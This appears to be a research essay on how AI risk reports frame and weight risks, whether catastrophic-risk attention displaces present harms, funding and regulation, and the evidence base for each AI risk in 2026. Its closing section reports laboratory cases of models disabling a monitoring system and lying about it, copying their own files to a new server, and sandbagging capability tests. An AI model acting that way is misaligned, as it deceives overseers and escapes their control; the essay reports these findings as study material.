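The actual division of space is close to equal shares, perhaps partly by coincidence, so the effect of page counts is hard to isolate. If a survey found that officials gave loss of control about 13% of their concern after reading the 2026 edition, they might have responded to the amount of text, or they might have seen eight headings and started from an equal one-eighth for each. The writers may also have tended towards equal shares when they gave each risk one short paragraph in the summary.

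The experiments also give a rough idea of how much the headings could affect readers. For the Decision Analysis Society, equal shares differed by 60 percentage points between the two lists, and the experts' estimates differed by 15 points, a quarter as much. The students' estimates differed by half as much as equal shares for NASDAQ and by the full amount for Jakarta. Equal shares for loss of control rose by about five points between the 2025 and 2026 editions. If officials responded like the people in these studies, the shorter list would raise their own figure for loss of control by between one and five points. This comparison is loose because the risks of AI are not mutually exclusive. It fits a fixed budget or a minister's limited time better than it fits probabilities.

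### What people do in real decisions

Officials may behave differently from students in an experiment when their answers have consequences. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed the experiments on splitting bias. All of the experiments reported the effect, and warning people about it did not reliably prevent it. The researchers then looked at 61 published cases in which experts, residents or other interested groups had weighted the goals of environmental and energy projects, and found no general tendency towards equal weights. On average, people gave their least important main goal a weight of 0.15 and their most important one 0.43. Only about 5% gave the two nearly equal weights.

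This is good evidence that readers don't simply divide importance equally among headings. People who care about a decision can tell large concerns from small ones. But how the goals were grouped still seemed to affect their weights. In 71% of the sets of weights that Marttunen and colleagues could compare, the average goal in the smallest group got more weight than the average goal in the largest. Often the two groups' totals were about equal, so each goal in the larger group got less. The groupings weren't random, though, so some of the small groups may have contained more important goals.

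By this pattern, readers would give loss of control more weight because it shares a group with only one other risk, and biological weapons less because they are one of four kinds of malicious use. The people in the 61 cases also had more help than most readers get. Analysts usually led them through the weighting in interviews, questionnaires or workshops, while an official reading a summary alone has no one to ask whether a short paragraph means a small risk.

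### Length and position in the news

Research on lists shows how headings might influence readers, but its participants did not compare a long section with a short one. The evidence on length comes mostly from studies of journalism. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, argued that readers learn how important an issue is from the amount of information in a news story and from its position. This effect, called agenda setting, concerns which issues people think about, not what they conclude about them.

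McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and found that the answers closely matched the issues in the news. Most later comparisons have produced correlations of 0.5 or more, where 1 would mean that news outlets and the public ranked the issues identically.

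A correlation does not show that the coverage caused the concern, because a war or a recession can increase both. A University of Kansas team compared 16 countries on five continents and found that the strength of coverage's effect on concern varied with people's age, education and politics, and with a country's wealth and press freedom (*Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country*, 2018). A report that goes to every government may therefore have different effects in different countries.

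The course text *Agenda Setting Theory* explains that people rely more on the news for issues they have no personal experience of, especially if the issue seems important and they feel they lack information. Loss of control fits this description better than fraud does, because few officials have any experience of an AI agent that evades its developer. Most have received scam messages, and some know a victim, so giving scams little space in a report may not persuade them that scams are rare.

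Still, agenda setting usually involves many stories over weeks or months. A single chapter, which an official may read once or not at all, is a much weaker signal. The studies support the general idea that length can suggest importance, but they can't show that eight pages on loss of control have more influence than five.

Position also affects how much weight readers give to information, though what comes first doesn't always get the most. *The Order Effect of Corporate Disclosure Forms Fish Tail Pattern* (2015) reports that when investors received the same company news in different orders, their valuations leaned towards whatever they read last. In another chapter of *Experimental Business Research*, 287 business students and financial professionals gave the most recent of five annual returns about twice as much weight as it deserved, although the researchers had explained that each year's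 return was independent.

If officials read a summary in the same way, they would give more weight to the last risk listed. That was copyright in 2025 and human autonomy in 2026, and neither has become the main subject of debate about AI. But investors who know they must set a price have a reason to read to the end, which a busy official may not have. An official who stops after the first paragraph would remember fraud and fake content instead.

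### Coverage of the UN panel's report

Press coverage of the UN panel's report in July 2026 shows that a headline may depend little on how much space a report gives a topic. Control of AI systems had no section of its own in the report and took up about a quarter of the summary's sentences on risk. Yet the headline in the technology magazine eWeek was *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). The quoted phrase came from Yoshua Bengio's statement to the press. Shein also presented the lack of any guarantee against such harm as the panel's own conclusion. Deaths linked to chatbots, which the panel put ahead of future catastrophe in its summary, appeared well down the article, after a section on AI's benefits.

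Other outlets chose differently. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw published *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026), which opened with loss of control and then turned to the concentration of power and the damage to shared facts. The article does not mention the deaths linked to chatbots. Abdulla supported the opening with sentences from the report, so Bengio's statement was not the only basis for leading a story with loss of control. Xinhua announced only the report's release in its headline.

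UN News' *'The science is here'* was more cautious in its headline, taken from the Secretary-General, than in its text, which used "catastrophic harm" in a subheading and in a quotation from Bengio. The article lists six of the panel's warnings about risk. Two are about keeping control of AI agents, and a third is partly about that. The others are about harmful chatbots, criminal hacking and the use of AI by malicious novices. None of the six is about bias, privacy or the environment.

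Of these four outlets, only eWeek led its headline with "catastrophic harm", so the claim that headlines led with it is too broad. But two of the four led with a danger that had no section of its own in the report. These four outlets can't show how the press as a whole covered the report.

The launch briefing gave journalists plenty of other material. According to the United Nations transcript, co-chair Maria Ressa offered three headlines: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. Ressa then spoke at length about how lies destroy the shared facts that democracy needs. Bengio mentioned possible "catastrophic outcomes" once in the opening remarks, along with the benefits of AI, threats to human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries.

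Reporters from Reuters, AFP, Al Jazeera and seven other outlets then asked questions. Five of the ten asked about concentrated power or the gap between countries, and none asked how people might lose control of AI. The AFP reporter mentioned the end of humanity, but only while asking whether the panel should make recommendations, as some climate scientists do. Rudaw's reporter, who later wrote the article that opened with human control, asked about the future of journalism.

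That contrast suggests that the choice of headline depends on more than the journalist's interests and the space a subject gets. A famous scientist's warning that nobody can rule out catastrophe is short, alarming and easy to quote, while a finding that AI works badly in most languages takes longer to explain. Ressa told the reporters that "careful, hedged, evidence-based warnings are quiet by nature" and lose to louder ones.

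### Which signals probably matter most

The evidence that readers take space as a sign of importance is weakest for page counts. Many readers never reach the body of a report, and the experiments on lists changed the headings, not the length of the text. Page counts may still matter indirectly, because specialists who read the body may pass on its emphasis when they advise a minister, and a subject with no section is harder to look up later.

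The lines in a summary probably matter more, because more people read them and they list the risks. Adding, removing or splitting a heading could have a larger effect than lengthening a paragraph, although the likely change for loss of control is only a few percentage points.

A press message can reach people who never open the summary. The coverage in eWeek shows that one sentence from a co-chair can become the headline, but it doesn't show that the headline changed any official's mind. Officials who saw it may already have had the report, or advisers who had read it. A team that spends months balancing its chapters would still be unwise to rush the press release.

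### An experiment with officials

A direct test would need people who actually brief ministers. Researchers could recruit 800 of them in several countries and give each a short assessment of the same eight risks, along with a press release. The facts would be identical for everyone, but four features would vary at random:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Section on loss of control | 4 pages | 12 pages |
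| Scams and sexual deepfakes | One shared heading | A heading each |
| Loss of control in the summary | First | Last |
| Opening of the press release | Recorded fraud | Possible catastrophe |

Each official would then divide £10 million among the risks, with an extra line for anything the report had left out. They would also say which risks they thought the writers considered most serious, and how strong the evidence was for each. The question about the writers would measure implicit weighting directly, because an official might infer from a long section that the writers are worried and still refuse to spend more on the risk.

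The researchers could test all four features on the same 800 people, because half of them would see each version of each feature. If the officials' budget shares had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two points. If officials divided the budget equally among the headings, giving scams and sexual deepfakes their own headings would raise the budget for them by almost ten points, and even a quarter of that increase would be large enough to detect.

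The hardest part of testing whether readers take space as a sign of importance would be making a section longer without making it more convincing. Eight extra pages of evidence ought to change a reader's mind, so the added pages would have to contain background, definitions and descriptions of methods instead. A separate group could read both versions and check that neither made a stronger case.

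The researchers should also let people read as they normally would, on a screen that records which pages they open. If most never opened the section on loss of control, its length could hardly affect them except through the contents page. A control group that read nothing would show what officials already believed. A follow-up a month later could test whether any effect lasted until the next budget meeting.

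## Whether attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Critics who called the 2023 Bletchley Park summit a distraction were making three causal claims. Warnings about catastrophe might make the public worry less about harms such as biased hiring software, shift research money, or change what governments regulate. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by four researchers, similarly warned that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract the public, other AI researchers and regulators.

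Evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the others. For example, voters can remain just as worried about bias while a ministry reassigns its only AI team to work on the risk of biological weapons.

The Noema essay at least offered a mechanism, arguing that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, accepted that attention is limited but pointed out that worry about extinction could draw it away from subjects unrelated to AI. Worry about one danger of a technology could also lead people to notice its other dangers.

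### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of the claim about public concern. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

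In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

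The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as good evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
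| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance. In Study 3 the same rating rose slightly, and the figures are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of 0.16. The difference between the studies could be chance,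 or British readers, who were only in Study 2, may have reacted differently.

The headlines also did not change the order of people's worries. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

After adjustment, only Study 1 supports the claim that the existential-risk headlines increased concern about immediate risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, overstates the result by concluding that they clearly did. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

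The experiments have other limits. Five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were people who sign up for online surveys. A commenter on the blog post also cautioned against assuming the reverse, that talk of present harms doesn't reduce concern about extinction. Researchers could probably check this with the same data, since one group read only about immediate risks.

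### Other evidence on public and expert concern

Study 3 partly repeated the first two experiments, but the same researchers ran it. Other evidence comes from different methods and mostly supports the same conclusion.

Grunewald studied Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023, a period that included the open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. A large rise in searches about existential risk was associated with somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most of the 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. This is weak evidence because the method is valid only if no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely.

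Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

AI researchers, who have heard more of these warnings than most people, don't seem preoccupied with them either. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, about 3% concerned existential risk and another 4% alignment and control. Bias accounted for 4.5%, misinformation for about 9% and malicious use for about 11%. Without an earlier survey for comparison, we can't tell whether the warnings changed anyone's priorities, but researchers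 plainly still worry about present harms.

### Why officials with fixed budgets may differ

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could give every risk a high rating at no cost. An official with a fixed budget can't do that.

Suppose an official divides £10 million between work on discrimination and work on loss of control, in proportion to their concern about each on a scale from 1 to 10. Their concern is 8 for discrimination and 4 for loss of control, so discrimination gets £6.7 million. A report then raises their concern about loss of control to 6. Discrimination now gets £5.7 million, although the official is as worried about it as before. If the report also persuaded the treasury to raise the budget to £12 million, discrimination would get £6.9 million, slightly more than at the start.

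An experiment could therefore find no distraction in people's opinions even if a ministry were cutting its work on bias. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but their article focuses on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

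A report also has limited space, but the safety report's page counts don't show that space simply moved from present harms to catastrophe, because the section on loss of control got shorter in 2026 too.

### Money for AI safety and AI ethics

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. When Loi and colleagues complained of "outsized resources", they cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to safety research. Coefficient Giving committed more than that, $352 million, in August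 2026 alone.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also lists other donors. The nine funders with figures for both years gave about $540 million in 2025 and expected to give almost $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another, and because the bulletin's estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is about $50 million higher than the funder's own figure.

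Funding for work on present harms has also grown, from a much lower base. According to Grunewald, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023, after a spring when extinction was constantly in the news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. The foundation's grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000.

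In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists democracy, education, culture, work and security as the areas they will support. Their shared fund made its first grants in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists DAIR and the AI Now Institute among the recipients of $500,000 each. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, to a new research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, 320 times the size of each of those grants.

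The foundations' pledge averages $100 million a year over five years, about an eighteenth of what the safety funders expected to give in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the pledge covers journalism and the arts as well as research, and governments, universities and companies pay for much of the work on fairness and privacy. But even with generous adjustments for these differences, private donors would still be giving far more to AI safety than to work on present harms.

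A large funding gap does not by itself show displacement, which would require evidence that some of the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. The main donors are different people, and Moskovitz and Tuna's billion dollars is separate from the Ford Foundation's money. Coefficient Giving also increased its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in the same year, so its AI work was not obviously growing at the expense of those causes.

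Loi and colleagues accept that work on present problems and work on long-term problems could inform each other. They argue that this fails when a funder relies on the calculations about future lives that they reject, because no evidence about discrimination could then change the funder's decision. This could explain why a particular donor never funds research on bias, but it doesn't show that the donor would have funded it without warnings about extinction.

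Work on catastrophic risks may divert researchers from present harms more easily than it diverts funding. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. A computer scientist who could study either biased lending or deceptive models might choose the better-paid job. If enough did so, AI ethics would lose researchers even while its funding rose.

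So far, publications don't show a decline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers accepted at six leading AI conferences:

| Subject | Papers in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 641 | +23% |
| Fairness and bias | 462 | +13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 405 | +14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 | +33% |

The number of fairness papers grew by about 50 but fell behind safety papers, which grew by about 120. The security and safety category covers far more than catastrophic risk, and papers accepted in 2025 can't reflect the 2026 grants.

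The clearest recent loss of funding for research on present harms came in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation cancelled hundreds of grants for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. According to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, the grants included work on reducing bias in medical information and on helping people detect deepfakes, and the cuts were part of President Trump's campaign against diversity programmes. The Spokesman-Review reported that the agency justified the cuts by saying that research should not favour some groups over others, that work on misinformation could infringe free speech, and that taxpayers' money should be spent efficiently.

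### What governments regulated after 2023

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked at the laws and orders that followed the extinction warnings of 2023 and found little sign that they neglected present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

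These are selected examples, and one of the paper's main authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. But Arvind Narayanan, who has no such tie and has long criticised talk of existential risk, reached a similar view. In a comment reproduced in the blog post on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and that the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. Both camps also lost when the Trump administration revoked the order in early 2025, which ended its provisions on bias and on dangerous capabilities.

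The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Grunewald finds this reasonable, since summits on the environment also tend to discuss climate change instead of litter. This reasoning depends on those processes and governments actually dealing with bias and misinformation.

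### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Bengio chaired the group that worked on technical safeguards.

The Code's first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider. The final Code specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and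 harmful manipulation.

Civil society groups protested, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also complained to the Commission that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they thought contradicted the law. The final version partly addressed these objections. It requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, but gives them considerable discretion over whether discrimination qualifies.

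The Act supports arguments both for and against counting discrimination as a systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Simple software can also reject job applicants unfairly, so a drafter could reasonably conclude that discrimination doesn't fit this definition. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems used in hiring and lending. But the definition expressly includes harmful effects on fundamental rights.

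The Code is fairly strong evidence of displacement, because experts had to choose which risks to make compulsory and took the one most closely tied to present discrimination off the compulsory list. But they could have included discrimination without removing biological weapons. The limit was how much work companies would accept, and AI companies had lobbied for a short list. Automated AI research, a concern of AI safety researchers, also lost its separate entry, although the drafters could treat it as part of loss of control. A general effort to shorten the list would explain both changes. Concern about catastrophe may therefore have determined which risks stayed on the list without being the reason it was shortened.

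### The renaming of Britain's AI institute

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

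The institute was supposed to study both bias and catastrophe, but it dropped bias. It also gained a team, jointly with the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The government was separating crime and national security from social questions, rather than present harms from catastrophes.

Politics is a likelier explanation for the change. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive regulation and insisted that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias". Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle presented the new name as part of the government's plan for economic growth. The timing doesn't prove that ministers were trying to please Washington, but it had become politically riskier that week to be associated with work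 on bias, while fear of catastrophe had not suddenly increased.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the announcement mostly withdrew a promise the institute had done little to keep, and concern about catastrophe may have shaped its priorities well before 2025. Comparing how many staff worked on bias before and after the change would help to test his account.

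The blog post on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggests that attention to present harms can also reduce attention to catastrophic risks. It argues that American officials came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with AI ethics, which made them less willing to listen to warnings about extinction. On that view, the British institute may have protected its work on catastrophic risks by dropping both the word "safety" and the subject of bias.

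## How well documented each kind of risk is in 2026

Whether a harm has happened, how often it happens and whether AI caused it are separate questions, and the evidence about a single risk can be good on one and poor on another. Criminals certainly use cloned voices to steal money, for example, but nobody has good figures on how much they steal. People who argue over which risks deserve attention and money often miss these differences when they call present harms documented and catastrophic risks speculative.

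In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues say the evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future systems, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They used only work published before December 2025, so they don't cover the UN panel's report of July 2026 or the incidents of that summer and autumn, which change how well documented several risks are.

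### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraudsters have used fake voices and videos to get executives to transfer millions and to convince ordinary people that a relative urgently needs money. Bengio and colleagues cite the OECD's incident database, in which monthly reports of events involving AI-generated content have risen sharply since 2021. The database counts only reported events, so some of the rise could reflect growing interest in the subject. It also misses the many victims who are too embarrassed to tell anyone.

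It is also hard to say how much fraud AI has added. A criminal who clones a voice might otherwise have sent a fake email. Investigators can often show that AI was used in a crime, but it is much harder to show that the crime would not have happened without it. The same problem arises in measuring AI's effect on cyberattacks and jobs.

Researchers have better numbers on sexual deepfakes. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% (about 350 people) said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true figure could be higher, because victims may not know such an image exists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more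 than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. These figures count different things, so nobody can add them up or work out a trend from them.

A popular statistic, from a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, is that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. This percentage doesn't show how many videos or victims there are. AI's role is clearer in deepfake pornography than in fraud, because people once needed skill to fake photographs, and apps now let schoolchildren make them of their classmates.

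### Bias and the other subjects dropped in 2026

Neither 2026 report gives figures on biased hiring or lending. Some of the strongest measurements of such bias come from experiments with job applications. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put different names on the same CVs and had three language models match them to job descriptions in nine occupations. Names associated with white people did better in 85% of the tests, and women's names in only 11%.

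Having a person make the final hiring decision may not prevent an AI system's bias from affecting it. Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Without biased advice, the participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they went along with it up to 90% of the time.

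These experiments are strong evidence that a biased model can cause discrimination, because the researchers changed only the names or the advice. They don't show how many real applicants lose jobs this way. Measuring that would require records from employers, who have little reason to publish them.

The UN panel has more data on AI that works badly for some populations. In a comparison of systems that sort patients by urgency, a tool built into a national health app was right 93% of the time and a comparable foreign tool was right 85% of the time. If the gap held elsewhere, the foreign tool would make 80 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. But this is only one comparison, and it does not show whether anyone was harmed.

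Data centres clearly cause environmental damage by using electricity and water, and only the totals are uncertain. Neither 2026 report estimates how many people AI surveillance affects or how much copyright holders lose.

The concentration of AI in a few countries and the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries are much easier to measure. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and everyone else has 10%. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies. These numbers measure conditions that could cause harms such as high prices or dependence on foreign companies, but they don't measure the harms themselves.

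### Manipulation and harm to chatbot users

AI systems can change people's minds in experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which participants answered trivia questions, and then either an AI system or another person tried to persuade them. The AI system shifted participants' beliefs by 17 percentage points, while people shifted them by 9. But Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI to manipulate people outside experiments was documented but not yet widespread.

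The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less consistent about elections. The main text of its report refers to documented cases in which deepfakes heavily influenced elections, but in a box on the same subject the panel acknowledges that experts dispute how far AI was responsible. The evidence better supports the box. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but that doesn't show that any of them changed votes. Romania's constitutional court did annul a presidential election over digital interference, but the role of the platforms' algorithms is still disputed.

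Some cases linking chatbots to mental health harm are very serious, but the evidence that chatbots caused the harm is weak. The panel cites a mother's testimony to the US Congress that a chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an intense relationship and failed to suggest professional help before he killed himself. Court cases make similar allegations. The panel also cites research in which chatbots gave harmful responses in 9% of interactions, but this figure does not measure how often users were harmed.

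Ordinary mistakes by AI systems have led to medical misdiagnoses, flawed legal briefs and financial losses. Over-reliance can cause harm even when the system is right. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at spotting tumours unaided after several months of using AI to help with diagnosis. A single study can't show whether the loss lasts or whether it affects doctors elsewhere.

### Jobs for young workers and in call centres

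The best-known evidence on jobs is a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can do or help with many of the tasks. The fall is relative to other workers, so if their employment had grown by 10%, employment among the exposed young workers would have dropped by about 6.5%.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes from the contrast with Denmark, where data show almost no effect, that the same technology can have different effects in different institutional settings. That may be true, but the comparison is weak support for it. An American study cited by Bengio and colleagues also found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, so the contrast may have as much to do with age as with country. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 3% of a workforce, a 15% fall in their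 employment would lower total employment by less than half a percent, which could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

Other findings suggest that AI affects particular kinds of work. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT came out, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. In Britain, firms more exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

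None of this quite proves that AI caused the fall among young workers. Interest rates rose at about the same time, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, which suggests AI played a part, since a general slump should have hurt them too. But firms in trouble often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Employers' announcements are little help. The UN panel warns of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, and considers it a particular problem when companies blame layoffs on the technology.

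Call centres are a good place to look for job losses from AI because chatbots can do much of the work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

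The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) reports the industry association's figure that contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both findings can be right. The Philippine number includes other office services, and companies may be moving calls out of rich countries as well as automating them. If they are moving calls, AI didn't cause all the job losses in rich countries.

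### Cyberattacks

Hacking with AI and large effects on jobs were both on the 2025 list of emerging risks, but the evidence on hacking has grown more since then. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. In November 2025 one developer reported that attackers had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points.

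They were much less sure how far AI explained the growth in attacks. Attacks that exploit people's identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and they thought AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes. Ransomware and other destructive attacks rose by 87%, but they thought AI's contribution to these was limited and probably secondary. Better detection could also explain part of the rise.

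In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. That claim became hard to maintain after the summer, when agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. AI agents had also quickly become better at reproducing known flaws in real software. On a test of this skill cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

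Defenders benefit from the same skills. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025. After it started using advanced models to look for them, it fixed 423 in April 2026. A large number of newly discovered flaws could therefore mean that users are in more danger or that they will soon be in less, depending on who finds the flaws first.

### Biological and chemical weapons

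Neither the safety report nor the UN report describes a biological or chemical attack that AI made possible. The evidence is about what models can do. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

A skilled answer to a written question doesn't enable someone to build a weapon, so researchers also run "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies, which had few participants and used models that are now outdated, found little or no effect. In a more recent Anthropic study, models without the usual safeguards helped participants considerably. Bengio and colleagues think larger studies are needed to confirm this.

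Evidence on whether AI could help someone make a real weapon is thin, partly because testing this directly might break the law or produce findings that are dangerous to publish, so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret. Experts disagree about how much the remaining obstacles, such as getting equipment and regulated materials, would hold a novice back.

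Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. This shows that the companies' tests could not establish safety, which is a good reason for caution but not proof of danger, although people sometimes cite it as such. In July 2026 the UN panel agreed that AI was lowering the expertise an attacker would need, but said that the extent of the risk was still poorly understood.

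### Loss of control in laboratories

Researchers have seen AI models behave in ways that would matter in a loss of control. In one experiment, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. In another, a model copied files to a new server after being told that they were its own code. Some models also scored worse than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

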